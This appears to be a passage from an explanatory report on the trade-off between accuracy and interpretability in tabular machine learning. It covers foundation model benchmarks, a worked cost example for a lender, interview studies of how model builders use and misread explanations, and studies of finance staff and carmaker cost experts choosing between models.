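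Another limitation of TabArena is that it gave every method the same table, which may understate how accurate readable models can be. Erickson and colleagues acknowledge that better inputs could improve accuracy and change the ranking. The benchmark can't measure what Hoadley's analysts gained by constructing better inputs, or what Rudin gained by correcting the New York grid data.

### Tabular foundation models

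A tabular foundation model is a large neural network pretrained on a huge number of tables, which are often artificial. TabPFN is the best-known example. A lender can use the model without further training by giving it past loans, their outcomes and a new application. The network then computes a prediction from all of this data at once.

A foundation model that takes the lender's past loans as part of the input to every prediction is unusually hard to inspect. It never produces a separate formula for the lender, and its weights were learned from tables that have nothing to do with lending. With gradient boosting, a validator can at least examine the trees fitted to the lender's data.

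In June 2025, the version of TabPFN in the benchmark accepted at most 10,000 training records and 500 inputs. It led on the 33 data sets that fitted those limits. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, reproduce the full TabArena rankings as they stood sixteen months later, when the benchmark had grown to 99 entries. Foundation models held the top 19 places. The improvability figures are now:

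| Method | All 51 data sets | Predicting a category (38) | Predicting an amount (13) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBM, tuned | 21.2% | 22.7% | 16.9% |
| CatBoost, tuned | 16.9% | 19.2% | 10.3% |
| TabPFN-3.5 | 7.6% | 9.2% | 2.8% |
| LimiX-2 | 3.3% | 4.1% | 1.0% |

The EBM's figure rose from 15.0% to 21.2% mainly because the best models improved. Its gap to CatBoost did not widen. That gap is now about 5% of the EBM's error, compared with 8% in 2025, though the difference may be a result of the averaging. But the EBM's gap to the best single method roughly doubled, from about 9% to about 19% of its error. For an EBM with an AUC of 0.80, that would mean the best rival's AUC rose from about 0.82 to about 0.84.

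The foundation models achieved this with their default settings, while the EBM and CatBoost needed tuning. This strengthens the objection that interpretable models take more skill to build, since the most accurate alternative now takes very little skill.

The lead seems fairly general. *Seldon TFM family* (2026), a technical report on another foundation model, includes a later ranking of 109 entries in which newer versions of the same kind of model are still ahead. Recent foundation models also win about 83% of accuracy comparisons on TabBench, a separate benchmark of classification data sets, according to Mindful Modeler's *When trees still beat tabular foundation models*. NeuralkAI, a company that develops foundation models, runs TabBench.

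Tabular foundation models can need a lot of memory and be slow to make predictions. AIMultiple, a commercial technology analyst, found that LimiX-2 used about 124 GB of graphics memory on the largest data sets. It also notes that TabFM, a rival model, processes the training data again for every batch of predictions, while a trained gradient-boosted model returns predictions in microseconds. This could also slow down explanations, because SHAP and LIME need many predictions to explain one case. The computing bill can still be small, as AIMultiple's full run of Kumo-Tabular, one of the two leading models, cost $1.19.

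### Where the gap is large

The EBM falls further behind gradient boosting when predicting an amount, such as a price or next week's sales, than when predicting a category. TabArena also ranks methods by Elo rating, a system from chess where the difference between two ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. The October 2026 ratings imply that tuned CatBoost would beat a tuned EBM on about 67% of the data sets for predicting categories and about 90% of those for predicting amounts. The second figure is uncertain because the benchmark has only 13 such data sets.

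Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, found a similar difference among interpretable models. In more than 700,000 training runs, they compared nine interpretable methods on 137 data sets where the outcome was an amount, and seven on 79 data sets where it was yes or no. They limited the decision trees to six levels to keep them readable, and they did not test any black boxes.

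When predicting amounts, interpretable models varied widely in accuracy. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a short mathematical formula that fits the data, were the most accurate. Polynomial regression and a GAM built from small neural networks came next, and ordinary linear models were near the bottom. For yes-or-no outcomes, the EBM had only a slight lead, and the other methods' scores overlapped heavily, except for naive Bayes, which did badly. A retailer that forecasts demand therefore stands to lose more accuracy by using a linear model than a lender that sorts applicants into good and bad risks. One plausible reason is that a single yes-or-no outcome depends a lot on chance, and noise tends to shrink the differences between models.

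The yes-or-no results also bear on Rudin's complaint that CART can miss the best small tree. Billa and colleagues included a method meant to find that tree, and it showed no clear advantage in accuracy over the other methods, though it is designed to produce smaller trees. The researchers also say that methods designed to keep a model short take much longer to train, which they call an "interpretability tax".

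GAMs are weakest when an outcome depends on several inputs in combination, as *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) points out. Suppose a card payment is risky only if it comes from a new device, goes abroad and happens at night. An EBM has no term for all three features together, so its best fit will underestimate the risk of payments with all three and overestimate the risk of those with exactly two. A gradient-boosted tree can capture the combination by splitting on each feature in turn. The same paper describes GAMs as competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly when the data set is small.

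Interpretable models can be so much less accurate on images, audio and video that a black box may be the only feasible option. INSEAD Knowledge gives face detection and image-based medical diagnosis as examples. By contrast, an interpretable model may give up little accuracy on very noisy data such as share prices. INSEAD Knowledge reports that analysts at Morgan Stanley did well with rules as simple as buying shares in undervalued companies that had recently underperformed and were not too large.

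Company data also change over time, and TabArena deliberately leaves out tasks where that matters. Cheng and colleagues report results for BeyondArena, a newer suite of 142 data sets, some of which test models on later periods or on groups that were not in the training data. Their results include no GAM. Tuned CatBoost made about 14% less error than tuned linear models when predicting categories and 18% less when predicting amounts. The gap for amounts is 32% on TabArena, so linear models come closer to CatBoost on BeyondArena, but the two suites contain different data and the passage of time may not be the reason.

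In *Balancing Predictive Performance and Interpretability in Machine Learning*, Obster, Ciolacu and Humpe (2024) tested whether accuracy falls steadily as models become more interpretable. Their models predicted daily bicycle counts in four cities from inputs that included the weather, public holidays, lockdowns and new bike lanes. They trained three versions of each type of model, one with few parameters, one with many, and one with a tuned number of parameters. They ranked all the models by interpretability and compared that ranking with accuracy on the held-out half of the data.

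In these data, the more interpretable models were significantly less accurate among models that a person can read, but there was no such relationship among black boxes. The researchers warn against applying the result to other data. It also depends on their ranking of interpretability, which nobody tested on users. They ranked models by type, following an existing order, and used the number of parameters only to separate models of the same type. A linear model with a thousand inputs therefore ranks above every model of a type lower on the scale, however small that model is.

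### Measuring interpretability with people

Almost every comparison of accuracy and interpretability measures accuracy carefully but simply assumes that trees and linear models are the most interpretable and neural networks the least. Two studies instead asked people about interpretability.

In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) studied two real policy problems. They tested how well people understood each model, for example by whether a person could anticipate its output or name its most important input, and also asked people how well they thought they understood it. They found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability, and the models that researchers call interpretable were no easier for people to understand than black boxes.

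The researchers suggest two reasons. Supposedly readable models have weaknesses of their own, and extra information about a model may confuse people and make them do worse on the objective tests. The tree limit in Billa and colleagues' benchmark shows how a supposedly readable model could be hard to understand. A tree with six levels can contain 63 questions and 64 endings. It is easy to follow one applicant through it, but few people could describe the whole tree from memory.

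Herm, Heinrich and colleagues (2023), in *Stop Ordering Machine Learning Algorithms by Their Explainability!*, ran two experiments with users. In the first, people judged five common classes of model on two data sets. Their judgements showed a much less gradual trade-off between accuracy and explainability than the smooth curve researchers usually draw. The trade-off also varied with the situation, including how complex the data were. In the second experiment, adding post-hoc explanations to complex models could make them seem more explainable, but the effect depended heavily on the type of explanation.

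If these results hold more widely, they undermine the usual chart even where its accuracy axis is right. The DARPA chart gives each type of model one fixed position for explainability. But when people rate explainability themselves, some types get similar scores, and a type's score can change with the data or the display. A better chart would plot each individual model as rated by a specific group of users, and the points might not form a line.

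The studies do not show that a black box is as easy to check as a scorecard. A user's ability to predict a model's output is good evidence of understanding, at least for cases like those in the test. Asking users which input matters most is a less reliable test for a black box, because the correct answer has to come from a post-hoc method that may be unfaithful to the model, whereas a scorecard's points show it directly. Users' impression that they understand a model is weaker evidence still. A loan officer who needs a sensible account of a typical case may be content with either kind of model, but a validator looking for a rare fault has more reason to insist on one whose workings can be inspected.

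### What a gap is worth

Suppose a lender receives 100,000 applications a year and declines 10,000 of them. With a readable model, 2,000 of the people declined would have defaulted, compared with 2,100 with a black box. Each default costs the lender $6,000, and each good loan earns $600.

Since both models decline the same number of people, the black box turns away 100 more future defaulters and 100 fewer good customers. The annual difference is

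$$100\times\$6{,}000+100\times\$600=\$660{,}000$$

The black box makes 200 fewer mistakes in 100,000 decisions, so its accuracy is only 0.2 percentage points higher, which would look tiny in a benchmark. A gap described as "less than 1% less accurate" can therefore be worth a lot of money.

A lender that uses a black-box model also has to pay someone to check the explanations of the model's decisions before sending them to applicants. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2026) lists ways in which explanations fail, with examples from credit scoring. An explanation may cite the applicant's stable employment when the model never used it. Running approximate SHAP twice with different random seeds may produce two different sets of important inputs. A chart of SHAP values may mean nothing to an applicant who was refused a loan.

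Imagine that the extra work requires two more validators, at $350,000 a year in total, and $10 for each refusal to produce and check the reasons. Faults also take longer to find. Say that one occurs every other year, that finding it takes three weeks longer than it would in a readable model, and that it loses $50,000 a week at this volume of lending. That averages $75,000 a year. If every item except the validators grows with the number of applications, the result depends heavily on the lender's size:

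| | 20,000 applications | 100,000 applications | 1,000,000 applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from better predictions | $132,000 | $660,000 | $6,600,000 |
| Extra validators | −$350,000 | −$350,000 | −$350,000 |
| Explaining refusals | −$20,000 | −$100,000 | −$1,000,000 |
| Slower repairs | −$15,000 | −$75,000 | −$750,000 |
| **Net gain from the black box** | **−$253,000** | **$135,000** | **$4,500,000** |

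With these invented costs, the black box pays for itself above about 72,000 applications a year. The repair cost is the least certain figure. A single fault left unnoticed for an extra three months would cost the middle lender about $650,000, nearly all of that year's gain. But a readable model may cost more to build, which would favour the black box. If a foundation model caught 2,300 defaulters instead of 2,100, its advantage over the readable model would be $1.98 million before costs, enough to change the decision for many smaller lenders.

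All of this assumes that the 100 extra defaulters reflect a real difference between the models. If the lender tests both on 10,000 past applications, it should expect a difference of only about 10. Suppose the black box catches 35 defaulters whom the readable model misses, and the readable model catches 25 whom the black box misses. If the models were equally good, chance alone would give the black box a lead of 10 or more among those 60 defaulters about 12% of the time. On 100,000 applications, a lead of 350 to 250 would be very unlikely to arise by chance. Even then, the lender can't tell how the models compare on people it refused in the past, because it never learns whether they would have repaid.

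## What do the people who build models want from explanations?

Model builders mostly use explanations to check their own models. They also use them to choose inputs, persuade colleagues and get models through internal review. Post-hoc explanations can be good enough for several of these purposes if builders read them correctly, but experiments suggest that builders often misread them.

*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) reports interviews with about 50 people from some 30 organisations. Around 20 were data scientists who did not yet use explanation tools and described what they hoped to get from them. The rest described how their organisations already used explanations, which rarely reached customers. In five of the paper's eight examples, the explanations went to engineers, and in the other three they went to loan officers, risk analysts and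 content moderators. Explanations often clashed with what experts in the field believed, and some took too long to compute while a customer waited.

For *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) interviewed 22 people at 20 companies for an average of 52 minutes each. Most were data scientists or machine-learning engineers, whose models assessed credit, ranked advertisements or predicted deaths in hospital. The researchers asked them when and why interpretability mattered in their work, and who else it involved. Much of the work was communication, as builders repeatedly discussed their models with "model breakers", such as doctors, product managers and auditors, who know the field and look for faults.

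Habiba, Habib and colleagues interviewed 14 practitioners at 11 companies, nine of them German, for *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?* (2024). Ten of the 14 found it hard to explain models to people without technical training, and seven complained that there was no standard way to do it.

Builders' aims seem to have changed little since the older interviews. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project that used explanations. Twenty wanted to understand patterns in their data, 20 to increase trust and 18 to debug a model. Only three mentioned complying with regulations, whereas a large proportion of Hong and colleagues' interviewees called compliance a main reason for interpretability. The difference may be because many of Hong's interviewees worked in banking or healthcare.

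None of these samples can show how many builders care about explanations. Hong and colleagues first recruited acquaintances who had dealt with interpretability, Habiba and colleagues first recruited personal and LinkedIn contacts, and both then asked for referrals. Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer. The studies are better evidence of what interested builders do with explanations.

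### Finding faults and choosing inputs

Builders often begin with individual cases. Hong and colleagues' interviewees worked with experts to collect cases with known answers, and looked for unusual ones that the model might get wrong. They also checked which inputs mattered most. One consultant said that the top few were usually "rather banal", but that a client might learn something from the fifth or sixth.

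A company in Bhatt and colleagues' study used heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that a model relies on, to check software that recognised drivers' facial expressions. The heatmaps showed that the software's detector for raised cheeks relied on the mouth, because people tend to raise their cheeks when they smile.

A post-hoc explanation is often enough for this kind of work because it only has to raise a suspicion that the builder can then test. If a chart suggests that a credit model relies on the branch where someone applied, the builder can remove that input, retrain the model and see what changes. If the chart was misleading, the builder has lost only an afternoon. But a chart that looks fine doesn't show that the model has no faults. A builder who needs that assurance is better off with a model that a person can check in full, such as a GAM.

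Builders also worry about how reliable the explanation methods are. A data scientist in finance told Hong and colleagues that LIME was "highly volatile", because its results changed from run to run, and that SHAP was more consistent but still an estimate. The software is also easy to misuse. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports that reading LIME's output in the most obvious way reversed every explanation. A lender that made the same mistake might conclude that missed payments lower the risk of default. To guard against this, the researchers now run a test on a black box whose output they know rises with one input.

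Sometimes the problem comes from outside the model. One of Hong's interviewees had asked a colleague to check a model's settings before it went live, and the colleague suggested reusing the old ones. The interviewee said the hardest part of such problems was working out whether the model or the surrounding software had caused them. Neither an interpretable model nor a post-hoc explanation would show which it was.

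Explanations can also help builders choose inputs. A data scientist with 60 inputs told Bhatt and colleagues that "maybe it's equally effective if I just have 5". Builders can use a SHAP ranking to decide which inputs to try dropping, then check on held-out data whether accuracy suffers. The ranking can mislead when two inputs carry the same information, because SHAP splits the credit between them and both look unimportant. If five inputs do work as well as 60, the resulting model may be simple enough to read.

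Some builders train a model mainly to learn from it. A data scientist at a social media company wanted to know which features of the service were associated with users returning, and told Hong and colleagues that accuracy mattered less than it would elsewhere. Another interviewee had built a model to detect faults in oil pumps. Stopping a pump costs money, and managers ask why it was stopped. An interpretable model suits these projects because the company wants to learn the pattern the model found, and a post-hoc explanation could misrepresent it. The model still has to be reasonably accurate, as Breiman argued. Even an accurate model shows only correlations, which may not reveal what causes users to return or pumps to fail.

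### Persuading colleagues and satisfying reviewers

Many of the people Hong and colleagues interviewed said that persuading others to trust a model often took priority over understanding it themselves. For example, a data scientist who built models for intensive care doubted that the team could "get away with providing a black-box model", because staff would not use one without an explanation.

In finance, explanations sometimes had the opposite effect and made it easier to use a black box. A data scientist who had spent years winning over auditors, lawyers and fair-lending staff said that their trust gave the team more flexibility, including over which types of model it could use. This is reasonable if the explanations are faithful, but a team can win the same freedom with a persuasive chart that is wrong. One of Bhatt and colleagues' interviewees said that senior staff strongly promoted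 explainability, but that it sometimes became just a box to tick.

Reviewers can find out how a model responds to small changes without reading it. They can alter an applicant's income slightly, run the model again and look for unexpected jumps in the result. But they can't try every possible applicant, so they need more than such tests to be sure that a model never behaves in a certain way.

One of Hong's interviewees, the head of machine learning at an internet company, gave users such assurances without making the whole model readable. Her team built rules about the direction of an effect into the model. For instance, a better grade average or law-school test score could never count against someone. If $f$ is the model's score and $x'$ is the same person as $x$ with a higher grade average, the rule is

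$$f(x')\ge f(x)$$

The team enforces this rule for every possible person, so nobody has to infer from a sample of explanations that it holds. Common gradient-boosting software can impose such rules too. If a rule reduces accuracy, the builder has to find out whether the data are faulty or the expectation was wrong, and the interviewee said that builders lacked good tools for this.

### Do builders read explanations correctly?

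Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 people at a large technology company use explanation tools. The task was to examine a model that predicted from US census data whether someone earned more than $50,000. Six participants had a GAM and its curves, and five had SHAP charts of a gradient-boosted model. The researchers had built in six problems that data scientists commonly face:

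| Problem | Participants who noticed it, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| For a tenth of high earners, the age was replaced with the average, 38 | 4 |
| The data came from 1994 and might not suit current use | 10 |
| The same type of employer appeared under three names | 1 |
| Two inputs recorded the same facts about education | 3 |
| Working hours were grouped into arbitrary bands | 3 |
| Twenty wrong predictions were too few to show how to improve the model | 8 |

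On average, each person noticed about 2.5 of the six problems, even though there were questions aimed at each one and any sign of confusion or suspicion earned credit.

The altered ages were a form of leaked data. The researchers had changed them only for high earners, so being 38 partly revealed the answer, and the model's predictions jumped at that age. One participant saw the jump on the GAM's curve and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." The curve showed the model's behavior accurately, but the participant treated it as a reason to believe the model instead of a reason to check the data. An interpretable model therefore protects a company only if the people who build it question what they read.

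Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. For about half of them, the researchers rearranged the labels on some charts so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. This group had less confidence in the model but was no less willing to deploy it. Across the whole survey, about two-thirds rated the model as more ready for deployment than not. Only 5.6% could accurately describe what the score on a chart of a single prediction meant, and about half did not understand it at all.

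GAM users read their charts more accurately than SHAP users and found the task less demanding. They were also more sceptical of the model when the labels were wrong. These results favour interpretable models, but two of the researchers, Nori and Jenkins, had helped to build the GAM software, and the groups had different models as well as different charts. But the team registered its comparisons in advance, which made it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards.

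People with more experience of machine learning read the charts better and were less willing to deploy the model. Builders may also do better at work, where they know their data and can run their own tests, which the people surveyed could not do. But better tools may not be a simple remedy. *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) reports a later experiment in which interactive features meant to encourage careful thought did not help.

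Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey suggests careful checking is still uncommon. Respondents chose explanation methods mainly because the methods were easy to use or popular, and only 10 of the 34 cited rigorous research. Eight had either not tested whether their explanations were faithful or had assumed they were. Yet 26 said explanations had helped them moderately or significantly. They may be right, but their impression is weak evidence, because most of Kaur's participants also felt confident while missing faults.

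### When two explanations disagree

Builders often apply several explanation methods to the same prediction and get different answers. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies, all of whom used such methods in their daily work. Twenty-two almost always used more than one, and 21 had often seen them disagree. One described a loan refusal where two explanations disagreed on whether a bankruptcy had counted for or against refusing the loan.

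Interviewees cared most about which inputs came top, in what order and in which direction they pushed the prediction. Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into measures. If $T_A$ and $T_B$ are the $k$ most important inputs according to two explanations, then

$$\text{feature agreement}=\frac{|T_A\cap T_B|}{k}$$

Stricter versions count a shared input only if it also has the same rank or the same direction in both. Take this invented example with $k=3$:

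| Rank | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Missed payment (raises risk) | Low income (raises risk) |
| 2 | Low income (raises risk) | Missed payment (raises risk) |
| 3 | New account (raises risk) | Number of cards (raises risk) |

Two of the three inputs match, so feature agreement is 2/3. Neither of those two has the same rank in both lists, so rank agreement is 0. A builder looking for faulty data could work with either list, but a lender that has to tell an applicant the main reason for a refusal would have a problem, because the lists rank different inputs first.

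The researchers compared six methods on a neural network with seven inputs, trained on the COMPAS data about criminal defendants. In 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two methods ranked the inputs in broadly opposite orders for some defendants. The methods agreed better on which five inputs were most important, but some overlap was guaranteed, because any two sets of five inputs out of seven must share at least three. The methods generally disagreed more on a credit data set with 20 inputs.

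Two explanation methods can disagree without either being wrong, because they may measure different things. For example, suppose a linear model scores an applicant with exactly the average income. A method that measures how much a small change in income would alter the prediction may rank income first. SHAP assigns income a value of zero, because this applicant's income is the same as the average. A builder has to know which of these measurements matters before choosing a method.

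Few builders seem to choose that way. In a separate online study, Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of explanations to 25 people, 13 from universities and 12 from companies. When participants thought two explanations disagreed, they often preferred a method because of its theory, because it was new, or because it was the usual choice for tabular data. About a third of the reasons they gave were that one explanation matched their intuition better. Intuition is a poor guide for finding a model's faults, because an explanation that exposes a fault is likely to look wrong.

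The paper's best-known figure is that 86% of practitioners, or 12 of the 14 who said they encountered the problem at work, either used arbitrary rules of thumb or did not know how to resolve disagreements. Seven had personal rules and five described no method. The other two proposed measuring how faithful each explanation was. The sample is too small to support a precise percentage, but Moshkovitz and colleagues later found a similar difficulty when 15 of 34 people said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality.

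*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes letting builders control the amount of disagreement between explanations when they train a model. This could spare them some confusion, but two explanations can agree and both be unfaithful to the model.

On the COMPAS data, Krishna and colleagues' logistic regression was right 84% of the time, the same as their neural network. On the credit data, it was right 74% of the time and the network 70%, a difference of only eight people in a test set of 200. A company with these data could use the logistic regression and read its weights instead of choosing between post-hoc explanations.

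### What builders say about accuracy, and what they choose

Habiba and colleagues asked their 14 interviewees what they had to trade for explainability, and seven named accuracy. One said that "we have to scale down to make it explainable", and another that "better explainability leads to poor results". Even if the researchers had picked the sample at random, it is so small that the share among all builders could be anywhere from about 23% to 77%.

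More interviewees, nine in all, were concerned about security and privacy. One had worked on detecting car insurance fraud and worried that detailed explanations would help fraudsters avoid detection. Six mentioned slower systems or higher costs.

The builders who expect to lose accuracy are often right that they will, but they don't say how much. In Kaur and colleagues' study, the GAM was right for 90.7% of the test cases and the gradient-boosted model for 90.4%. But *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* found a loss on its data, with an AUC of 0.917 for the black box and 0.900 for a GAM. Builders who expect a much larger loss may have tried only basic linear models.

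Builders say they accept lower accuracy when something else matters more. Two of Habiba's interviewees said the priority depended on the application. Explainability might come first in a sensitive system that uses private data, whereas accuracy should come first in internet search. A doctor who worked on a model that predicted deaths told Hong and colleagues that, besides being highly accurate, the model had to avoid "catastrophic misclassification", such as missing a critically ill patient. That is a reason to count some errors more heavily than others, which could favour either kind of model.

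These are stated preferences, which may differ from what builders do under a deadline. None of these studies observed a team choosing between an interpretable model and a black box for real use. Kaur and colleagues observed people at work, but gave them the model. More recent research still relies on self-reports. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), for example, draws on interviews with practitioners about their motives, methods and difficulties.

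The closest evidence comes from accounts of past decisions. One organisation in Bhatt and colleagues' study, which helps financial institutions explain credit models, lets data scientists train a model to the accuracy they want and adds Shapley explanations afterwards. Risk analysts review these explanations before launch to see whether the model relies on the inputs a person would use. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* offers some support for this approach, because it found that a second predictor built from the explanations alone was only slightly less accurate than the black box. The explanations therefore contained most of the information needed to make the predictions, but the test did not show whether an analyst would understand them. Rudin's objection also applies, because a predictor can match a black box's outputs while using different inputs.

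Other builders have given up black-box models. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) describes researchers who trained several algorithms and then deployed a transparent logistic regression to avoid a risk. Bhatt and colleagues also note that many organisations still use older methods such as logistic regression, and suggest that this is probably because they need simpler models. Habit or cost could also explain it.

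The company with the facial-expression software found a compromise for detecting drowsy drivers. It uses separate neural networks to recognise signs such as yawns and closed eyes, then combines the results in a simple model. An engineer can see how much each sign contributed to a warning, though not how the software recognised a yawn.

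## What do business users and executives want?

Business users want accuracy as well as explanations, though people often assume that accuracy is mainly a concern for model builders. Those in finance tend to describe accuracy as a requirement a model must meet before they will consider it. Among the models that are accurate enough, they prefer one whose results they can explain to other people. In a study at a carmaker, cost experts usually gave up some accuracy for results they could explain. What executives want is less clear, because two large surveys seem to have opposite results.

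### Accuracy as an entry requirement

Evite and colleagues interviewed 20 people who worked with AI in finance, mostly in Europe, between April and November 2025. They asked each person to rank accuracy, ease of understanding, compliance, cost and speed by importance, and then explain the ranking. The researchers wanted to learn about business users, but eight of the 20 were developers or technical project managers. The others were senior leaders, analysts and non-technical managers.

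The researchers concluded that a model must be accurate and compliant before it can be used, and that whether staff then adopt it depends on how easy it is to understand. Cost and speed limit what is feasible. The researchers did not publish how many people ranked each item first, because the sample was small and they used the ranking mainly to start a discussion. Their conclusion therefore depends on the reasons people gave.

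Those reasons show that a low rank can mean either that something doesn't matter or that the company already has it, so counting only first places could have been misleading. One senior manager ranked accuracy high because a client who received a wrong answer would never use the tool again. But a project manager at another bank called accuracy a "solved problem" because the models the bank was allowed to use were already stable and predictable. Several people ranked compliance low because they considered it a given.

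A precondition works differently from a trade-off. In a trade-off, a large enough gain in ease of understanding can make up for any loss of accuracy. With preconditions, a company first rejects every model $m$ that breaks the rules or falls below some minimum accuracy $a$, and then picks the easiest of the rest to understand:

$$\max_{m}\ \text{ease}(m)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{accuracy}(m)\ge a\ \text{ and } m \text{ complies}$$

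Suppose a lender requires an AUC of at least 0.78. Its scorecard reaches 0.76, its GAM 0.80 and its gradient-boosted model 0.81, and all three comply with the rules. The scorecard falls short, and the lender chooses the GAM because it is easier to understand than the boosted model. Its managers can truthfully say that accuracy comes first, even though they did not choose the most accurate model. If they had set the minimum at 0.805, they would have chosen the boosted model with the same preferences.

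The five items also overlap. A consultant who certifies AI systems told Evite and colleagues that a financial company "would just not get the approval" without explainability. A manager at an AI vendor said explanations were "for the regulator mostly", and two project managers at one bank believed European supervisors forbid black boxes in decision-making. Someone who ranks compliance first and ease of understanding fourth may therefore still insist on explanations, so it is hard to conclude from the interviews that accuracy matters more to these people than explainability.

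"Accuracy" also meant different things to different people. People who worked on credit scoring meant few wrong predictions and stable results over time, while those who worked on tools that answer questions from a bank's documents meant that the answers came from the documents. The interviews covered both kinds of system, so the comments about accuracy are only partly about predictive models.

Business users also have little time to study an explanation. Financial crime investigators may have one to three days to clear a case. A project manager at a bank warned that staff would ignore a model that took an hour to respond: "They would rather type." Developers were more patient, and one was happy to run a job overnight. Some explanations add to the delay. One developer pointed out that finding a counterfactual for a large model can take a great deal of computation.

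### A chart that the business team could not read

One of the developers had built a credit model for a bank in Asia. It used unusual facts about customers, such as how often they logged in to the bank's app or used cash machines. Some of what it had learned was surprising. For example, having a personal loan but no credit card counted against a customer. The developer showed SHAP plots to the business team, who could not understand them because they were "so used to the regression coefficients".

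SHAP values differ from one customer to the next, unlike a regression coefficient, which applies to every customer. The same number of app logins can raise one customer's score more than another's, and a summary plot may contain thousands of dots instead of the single number per input that a team might expect.

The developer solved the problem by sorting the inputs by hand into three groups: those where a higher value raised the prediction, those where it lowered the prediction, and those with a more complicated pattern. This matched the way the team already thought about models, and the bank then used the black box. The developer told Evite and colleagues that the bank's credit card base subsequently grew by 40%, bringing in about $5 million in transactions. This account comes from the person who built the model, and nobody knows how much the bank would have grown without it.

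This team needed a translation more than a simpler model. Regression coefficients are not easy to understand, but the team had worked with them for years, so a model seems readable partly because it is familiar. In the translation, the label "complicated" gave managers almost no information, even though complicated patterns are the main thing a black box can learn that a linear model cannot. The business team therefore learned least about the parts of the model that were new to it. Model builders elsewhere have started using language models to reword SHAP results, which may save work but can introduce new mistakes.

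### Sentences or points?

If business users want something simpler than a chart, they still have to choose a format. Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026), in *How Simple Can It Get?*, asked finance staff and AI researchers to compare four ways of writing the same model. They began with a classifier that is a single equation:

$$z(x)=\alpha\prod_{j} x_j^{\beta_j}$$

Here $z$ is the log-odds of default. When $\alpha$ is positive, an input with a positive exponent $\beta_j$ raises the risk as it grows, and an input with a negative exponent lowers it. The size of the exponent shows how strong the effect is. Nothing in the loan model was hidden, but it had 42 inputs, so few people could have made sense of it.

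The researchers cut the loan equation to seven inputs and then simplified it in three ways. A directional rule keeps only the direction of each effect. A scorecard turns each input into a yes-or-no condition, such as whether a payment is below the median, and gives it one to five points. A tally gives every condition one point.

They showed all four versions to 14 people with a background in finance or risk and 20 AI researchers, for both the loan model and a model of online-shopping fraud. Each person chose the version they would prefer to use in practice:

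| Format | Loan example, shortened | Finance and risk | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equation | Interest received to the power 1.92, times total payment to the power −1.77, and so on | 14% | 10% |
| Directional rule | Predict default when interest received is high, total payment is low, and so on | 57% | 18% |
| Scorecard or tally | Add 5 points if interest received is high, 5 if total payment is low, and so on; flag at 11 points out of 17 | 29% | 72% |

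The sample was small: the 57% represents 16 of 28 choices, two from each of 14 finance respondents, three of whom also did AI research. Still, the two groups differed widely. The difference probably wasn't due to comprehension, because for every format at least 92% of answers correctly identified how a given condition affected the prediction.

Familiarity does not explain the result either, because the traditional choice in lending would have been a scorecard. Finance staff may have wanted a reason they could copy almost word for word into a file note, which a directional rule provides. Nobody could apply that rule by hand, because it doesn't define "high" or "low", whereas a scorecard gives a definite result that anyone can check. AI researchers may have wanted such a procedure, though Lumadjeng and colleagues did not test either explanation.

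None of the respondents knew how well each version predicted. The researchers measured predictive performance with the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises what share of flagged cases are real defaults or frauds across different cut-offs. A random ranking would score about 0.10 on the loan data and 0.09 on the fraud data, and a perfect one would score 1.

| Format | Loan default | Online-shopping fraud |
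|---|---|---|
| Shortened equation | 0.885 | 0.647 |
| Directional rule | 0.642 | 0.639 |
| Scorecard | 0.329 | 0.333 |
| Tally | 0.300 | 0.291 |

The format that finance staff preferred was also much more accurate than the points formats, but they can't have chosen it for that reason. The accuracy gap doesn't show that scorecards are bad models, because the researchers deliberately set every cut-off at the median to isolate the effect of yes-or-no conditions. A lender would choose its cut-offs carefully. The loan figures are also little help in judging how well the model would decide applications, because it uses interest and payments received, which a lender learns only after making the loan and which may partly reveal the outcome.

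Simplifying a model can also change its results. On the loan data, the directional rule reversed the full equation's order for roughly a fifth of all pairs of borrowers. If a bank made decisions with the equation but showed its staff the rule, the staff would have an inaccurate explanation of those decisions. In the fraud example, the shortened equation gave the account holder's recorded sex almost no weight. But the tally flags an account only when all four of its conditions are met, and one of them is that the sex indicator equals 1, so it could never flag anyone recorded as the other sex.

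### Choosing a model when the errors are known

Hammann and Wouters (2025), in *Explainability Versus Accuracy of Machine Learning Models*, did tell users how accurate each model was before asking them to choose. The users were 40 cost experts at a German carmaker. Their job includes estimating how a design change, such as adding a panoramic roof, would affect the cost of a car still in development, and they have to defend their estimates to engineers, purchasing staff and senior managers. They had almost 11 years of relevant experience on average but knew little about machine learning.

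The researchers compared linear regression, gradient boosting and case-based reasoning on the company's own data. Case-based reasoning bases its estimate on what similar cars cost in the past. In a call of about an hour, each expert heard how the models worked, watched short videos of them and learned their measured errors. The expert then chose a model for each of 16 situations, for a total of 640 choices across all experts.

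| Model | Measured error | Accuracy rating, out of 7 | Explainability rating, out of 7 | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case-based reasoning | 13.84 | 3.25 | 6.69 | 27% |
| Linear regression | 10.96 | 4.58 | 6.08 | 47% |
| Gradient boosting | 8.77 | 5.85 | 2.67 | 26% |

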